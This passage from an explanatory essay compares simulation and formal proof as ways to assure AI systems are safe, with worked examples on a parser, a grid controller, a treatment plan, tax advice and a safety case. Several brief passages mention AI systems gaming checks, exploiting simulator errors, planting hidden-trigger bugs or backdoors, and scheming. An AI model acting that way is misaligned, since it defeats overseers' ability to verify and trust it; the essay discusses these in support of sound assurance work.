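| ARIA, moved from machine learning | £18 million | More tools |
| ARIA, cybersecurity | £22 million | Proofs about software and hardware |
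| LawZero, at launch | About $30 million | A predictor that estimates the risk of an AI's action |

These amounts come from funding calls and announcements, so actual spending may differ. At $1.35 to the pound, LawZero's initial $30 million was worth about £22 million, the same amount as the funding for ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects. But most of ARIA's other work also supports proof, so proof has received considerably more of this dedicated money.

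Some of ARIA's money helps both simulation and proof. An accurate model of a medicine supply chain, for example, is equally useful for either. The table also leaves out the simulators that car and robot companies build for their own products, which probably cost far more than everything in it combined. Those companies already have a commercial reason to estimate how often their machines fail. Funding to simulate a chatbot's effects on its users is much harder to find, although a risk estimate may be the only kind of assurance available for those effects.

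### What governments have adopted

Governments have supported guaranteed safe AI mainly as research. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, which AI researchers from several countries wrote, groups its research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Like the guaranteed safe AI framework, it includes specification and verification as steps in building a system. It is a list of research topics, so developers don't have to follow it.

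Existing AI laws don't require a quantitative guarantee of safety. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to prove that the probability of harm is below a limit. The California and New York laws on catastrophic AI risk don't set a maximum probability either. By contrast, aviation regulators conventionally expect any single fault that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

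Regulators could introduce such limits first where good world models exist, such as for an AI that controls a valve or a braking system. They would also need to know that a certificate applies to the system in use. A company might prove that one version of its controller is safe and then install another. It might also refuse to show its code to a regulator or a competitor. Ammann lists both problems as open and suggests adapting zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A regulator could then check that a secret controller meets a public specification, though this would be useful only if the specification were adequate.

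## Choosing between simulation and proof

A regulator who sets a limit on the probability of harm still has to decide what evidence to accept, as does anyone who receives an AI system's output. Most outputs need both simulation and proof. The practical way to choose between them is to make a separate claim about each possible harm, such as "the program never crashes" or "fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients have a severe reaction", and pick a method for each.

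### Six questions about each claim

1. Can anyone state the harm formally? A proof needs an exact definition, but a simulation can manage with less. Doctors who can recognise dangerous advice when they see it can label a sample of simulated conversations, even if none of them could write the definition. Labelling is slow, though. Showing that fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations are dangerous takes about 15,000 clean ones, or 500 hours at two minutes each. If the doctors can't agree even on individual cases, the claim has to be left to human judgement.

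2. Can anyone bound the environment? That means listing everything the surroundings might do, as in a nondeterministic model. "Any sequence of bytes" is a bound for a program's input, and "the car ahead brakes as hard as physics allows" is one for traffic. With a bound, a proof is worth trying. Without one, but with good data on how often things happen, simulation is the better choice. With neither, even the best forecast is a rough guide.

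3. How rare must the harm be? By the rule of three, a limit of 1 in a million takes 3 million clean runs. At one minute each, that is about two days on 1,000 computers, but the 3 billion runs for 1 in a billion take nearly six years. Limits that strict need importance sampling, splitting or a proof. Even a proof can't make up for a doubtful model. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model leaves out something disastrous, the real risk could be about 1 in 1,000, whatever the proof says about the model.

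4. How hard does the AI optimise against the check? Random runs are reasonable evidence about an output from someone who never saw the simulator. They are poor evidence if an AI has tried thousands of candidates, and a planted bug with a rare trigger can easily escape them. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* explains that a proof can rule out attacks that nobody anticipated, provided the specification is right. Stronger optimisation is therefore a reason to prefer proof and to spend more time on the specification.

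5. How soon does someone need the answer? Engineers can stop a simulation early and accept a wider interval, whereas half a proof guarantees nothing. If decisions have to come within minutes, engineers can prove a rule for a whole class of outputs in advance and leave only a quick check for each decision. The tank's gatekeeper works this way.

6. Who has to accept the answer? An owner who bears all the risk may be satisfied with a private simulation. A stranger would have to trust that the developer didn't repeat it with new random numbers until the output passed. Anyone can run a proof checker, but the stranger still has to read the theorem and decide whether it covers the right harm.

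The question about definitions comes first because more computing power may not answer it. Mike Dodds writes at the start of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, "Some things are difficult, and some things are merely expensive." AI has greatly reduced the work that many proofs require, but nobody can yet write a formal definition of harmful advice.

It also helps to ask a regulator what evidence it would accept before paying to produce it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that safety-critical uses of machine learning still need new standards, regulations and testing methods. Cofer (2023) describes how the aerospace company Collins, under a contract with the European aviation regulator EASA, proposed using formal methods to meet key certification objectives. Its practical example was a system that estimates a part's remaining useful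 life.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | Main cost | How it fails | Can an outsider recheck it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | A sample of what the model predicts | The model and its probabilities are accurate | Computing time, which grows as the limit gets stricter | It misses rare harms, or the AI exploits the simulator's errors | Yes, with the simulator and the random numbers |
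| Adversarial search | The failures it finds | The search looks in the right places | Runs of the simulator and a good search method | It finds nothing although failures exist | Each failure is easy to confirm, but a clean result isn't |
| Cautious estimate over several theories | Every theory on the list | The true theory is on the list | Data, plus a calculation for each theory | It omits the true theory or rejects almost everything | Yes, if the list is short |
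| Proof of a limit on the probability of harm | Every run of the model, weighted by probability | The probabilities, or the ranges given for them, are right | Finding a certificate, especially with many variables | The bound is too loose, or the probabilities are wrong | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Proof that harm can't occur | Everything the model allows | The model omits nothing relevant and the trusted base works | Finding the proof and repairing it after changes | Nobody finds a proof, or the specification omits the harm | Yes, with a proof checker |
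| Expert judgement | Harms that nobody can define or model well | The experts understand the subject | The experts' time | The experts share a blind spot | Only by asking other experts |

Proof has usually been the most expensive of these. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) noted that there was still considerable disagreement about whether it was practical outside a few life-critical projects. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a study of practitioners in industry and universities, confirmed that proofs require a lot of expertise. It also found less familiar problems, including the work of maintaining proofs, too little control over automated tools, and poor usability. AI now supplies much of the expertise, but maintenance is likely to remain a reason to choose simulation for a system that changes every week, because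 engineers can rerun a simulation overnight without rewriting anything.

### A file-parsing library

A file-parsing library, which turns a file such as an image into data that a program can use, is a clear case for proof. "No crashes or memory errors" has an exact definition, and the input can be any sequence of bytes. An average failure rate would be little use, since an attacker needs only one bad file and will send it on purpose. According to Anthropic, AI can now easily find and exploit bugs of this kind. The developer can also usually wait a few weeks for an answer.

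Tests are still useful for checking whether the library reads ordinary files as customers expect. If the developer runs the old and new versions on 300,000 customer files and finds no differences, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the versions disagree on fewer than 1 in 100,000 similar files.

Someone also has to decide what the library should do with a damaged file. A photo viewer might show whatever it can recover, but software for medical scans should probably reject the file, because a doctor could mistake a blank patch for healthy tissue.

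### A power-grid controller

Electricity companies can define many harms precisely, such as overloading a line, but they can bound only part of the environment. They know the capacity of each line but can only estimate demand and storms statistically. The choice between simulation and proof is becoming urgent. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

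Suppose three identical lines share a town's load equally, and each can carry 50 MW. An AI controller sometimes issues a command to switch one off for maintenance. A gatekeeper allows this only when demand is at most 45 MW. If one of the two remaining lines then fails, the last one carries at most 45 MW, which is within its capacity. This short proof covers every level of demand up to 45 MW and the failure of either remaining line.

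It also makes each decision fast, because the gatekeeper only has to compare demand with 45. Simulating every decision would be much slower. In five minutes, 1,000 computers could complete 5,000 one-minute runs, enough to support a limit of only about 1 in 1,700.

The proof leaves out two dangers, whose likelihood engineers would have to estimate from weather and demand records. Demand might climb above 50 MW before the crew reconnects the third line, or both remaining lines might fail together. If each line fails on 1 day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 day in a million. But if a third of each line's failures come from storms that bring down both, both fail on about 1 day in 3,000.

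Deciding which customers should lose power first in a shortage is a political judgement that neither method can make. Once someone has made it, a verifier can check that the controller follows it.

### A treatment plan

According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a lack of trust holds back AI in high-stakes settings such as clinical decision-making. Some of the guarantees a hospital needs are easy to prove. Suppose an AI system plans a treatment that includes a drug with a maximum dose of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. A verifier can prove that no dose in the plan exceeds the maximum for the patient's recorded weight, and that the plan never combines two drugs listed as a dangerous pair.

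However, the proof relies on the record, which may be wrong. If a nurse enters 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, the verifier will allow up to 770 mg, even though the patient weighs 70 kg and should get at most 350 mg. Weighing the patient again would protect against this error better than a more elaborate proof.

Whether the treatment will work has to be estimated, mainly from trials and patient records, because nobody can simulate a whole human body in enough detail. If 2 of 1,000 similar patients had a severe reaction, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from about 1 in 4,100 to 1 in 140. The comparison with another drug may also be unfair if doctors gave that drug to sicker patients, but a trial that assigns the drugs at random avoids this problem. Doctors can reduce the remaining risk by starting with a low dose and testing the patient's blood.

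Even perfect estimates wouldn't determine the right plan. One patient may accept constant nausea for an extra year of life, and another may not.

### Advice on economic policy

Only a small part of economic advice allows proof. Suppose a government takes 20% of income above £12,000, and an AI system recommends taking 22% of income above £15,000 instead. For someone who earns x pounds, with x above 15,000, the new tax is lower if

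0.22(x − 15,000) < 0.20(x − 12,000),

which means x is below 45,000. People who earn £15,000 or less would pay no income tax at all. This proves that, at the same income, nobody earning under £45,000 would pay more.

The revenue from the change is harder to estimate. Economists can apply the new formula to existing tax records, but this assumes that nobody changes how much they work. To estimate the effect on jobs, they need models of how people and employers respond. Suppose five models produce forecasts ranging from 40,000 fewer jobs to 60,000 more, with an average gain of 10,000. Reporting only the average would be misleading, because the forecasts differ on whether employment would rise or fall. The policy also happens only once, in one country, so economists can't check the forecast against 1,000 repetitions.

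The decision is therefore mostly a judgement about who should gain and who should lose. A government can limit the harm from a mistake by trying the policy in one region first or giving it an expiry date.

Some researchers are extending formal methods to conversation. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at the programming-language conference PLDI, presented ways to certify safety properties of AI systems, including "catastrophic conversational risks". These methods could be valuable for dangers that people can define, but bad economic advice is much harder to define and may look no different from good advice until years later.

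### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to produce safety cases that include quantitative guarantees, and they allow the arguments to be empirical, theoretical or both.

The water tank makes a compact example. Suppose the owner adds the emergency pump that starts at level 7. The safety case must show that the tank overflows in at most 1 of 5,000 episodes:

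| Claim | Evidence | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| If the level sensor and the pump work, the water never reaches level 10 | A proof | None |
| The sensor misreads the level in at most 1 of 20,000 episodes | Records of 60,000 episodes without an error | 1 in 20,000 |
| The pump fails in at most 1 of 100 starts | 300 test starts without a failure | About 1 in 18,000 |
| Water can't reach the floor any other way | A plumber's inspection | No figure |

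The pump contributes so little because, with p = 0.25, it starts only about once in 182 episodes. Adding the two figures gives about 1 overflow in 9,500 episodes, well within the limit. Unlike multiplying failure rates, adding them is valid even if the sensor and the pump tend to fail together.

The proof doesn't depend on p, but the figure for the pump does. An owner who doubts the world model's value of p could instead assume that the pump may have to start in every episode, but reaching 1 in 20,000 would then take at least 60,000 test starts without a failure, rather than 300.

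Each estimate has a 5% chance of being too low, so the owner can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, the owner needs 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the requirements to about 74,000 episodes for the sensor and 370 starts for the pump.

The plumber's inspection doesn't produce a number, and inventing one would make the case look stronger than it is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging expert evidence by the diversity of the experts, the openness of their reasoning and how clearly they express uncertainty. It recommends judging a proof by whether the reasoning is sound and whether the verified model matches the system engineers built.

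A proof is easiest to obtain when it only has to cover a small part of a system. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) suggests proving selected contracts between software modules instead of whole applications. Galois' *High Voltage*, a joint project with Math, Inc., is attempting a proof for about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which encrypts network connections. These lines handle the "handshake", in which two computers agree on keys. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the idea to the computers that run AI models. Its design has as few features as possible and uses formal methods for the most critical components. Connectivity is limited and the software is fixed, so the design wouldn't suit most customers.

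Companies may also have to build a safety case around a component they didn't make. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explores this with a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants to use an advanced AI model. The researchers asked whether RobotCorp could rely on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. If RobotCorp doubted that case, it could add its own safeguards. For instance, a proven limit on the force of a robot's arm would hold whether or not the model was scheming.

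Outsiders can recheck a safety case only if they know exactly what it claims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) thank Mary Phuong, who led the original work, for clarifying its main claim before they started. A formal theorem would have made the claim precise, but reviewers could still have disagreed about whether it was the right claim.

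### How a proof can give false confidence

People may stop looking for problems once they hear that someone has proved a system correct. However, a proof covers only the conditions that its model allows. A proof about a drone's software can cover messages that nobody thought of, but it won't cover a broken propeller unless the model includes one. An article in Defense One (2025) overstated this coverage when it said that a proof guarantees the intended behaviour under all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined".

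Relying on proof can do more harm than good if it replaces other checks. Suppose a company has 100 AI-written programs with crash bugs that cost £1,000 each, and 20 with flaws that the specification doesn't cover, which cost £10,000 each. Human reviewers catch half of each kind, so the remaining damage is £150,000. If the company instead requires a proof that no program crashes and dismisses the reviewers, the number of faulty programs falls from 60 to 20, but the damage rises to £200,000. It could rise further if the AI learns to produce flaws that the specification doesn't cover.

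Keeping the reviewers as well as the proofs would reduce the damage to £100,000, so the example supports keeping reviewers but gives little reason to reject proof. Reviewers would also have less to read, since they could concentrate on the specification and the other assumptions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes this point, and adds that formal verification helped find an attack that let someone impersonate a client in a draft of TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects web connections.

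Supporters of proof can accept the rest of the criticism. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* concedes that the overall defence still has holes, like Swiss cheese, even if one module is "in some sense cheddar".

### How an estimate can give false confidence

More simulation runs narrow the interval around an estimate even if the model of the world is wrong, so a large simulation can make an estimate look much more reliable than it is.

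The problem is worse when someone is trying to defeat the check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite a kind of backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Running even a thousand times as many random tests would probably not reveal it.

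Defenders of estimates can reply that the alternative is often no number. A doctor has to choose a treatment even though nobody can prove which is best, and a rough figure with a realistic margin of error is better than a guess. People can also compare estimates with what happens later. If the tank overflows ten times in its first 10,000 episodes instead of the expected one or two, the owner knows something is wrong with the model.

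Estimates can work well for bridges, whose failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade partly because of better theory, as Dalrymple and colleagues report. But unlike a bridge, an AI system that optimises against a simulator searches for errors in the engineer's calculations. Estimates are therefore most trustworthy when the AI had no access to the test and people can observe the results before much harm occurs. For an adaptive system whose first failure could be a disaster, a good estimate may be a reason to start a small trial, but it isn't enough to justify full use.

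A document that contains both kinds of evidence can also mislead because the proof may make the estimates beside it seem more credible. If the AI's tax advice is labelled "formally verified" because of the £45,000 result, a minister might put too much trust in the jobs forecast on the next page. The label should be only on the claim about income tax, and the forecast should appear with the full range from the five models.
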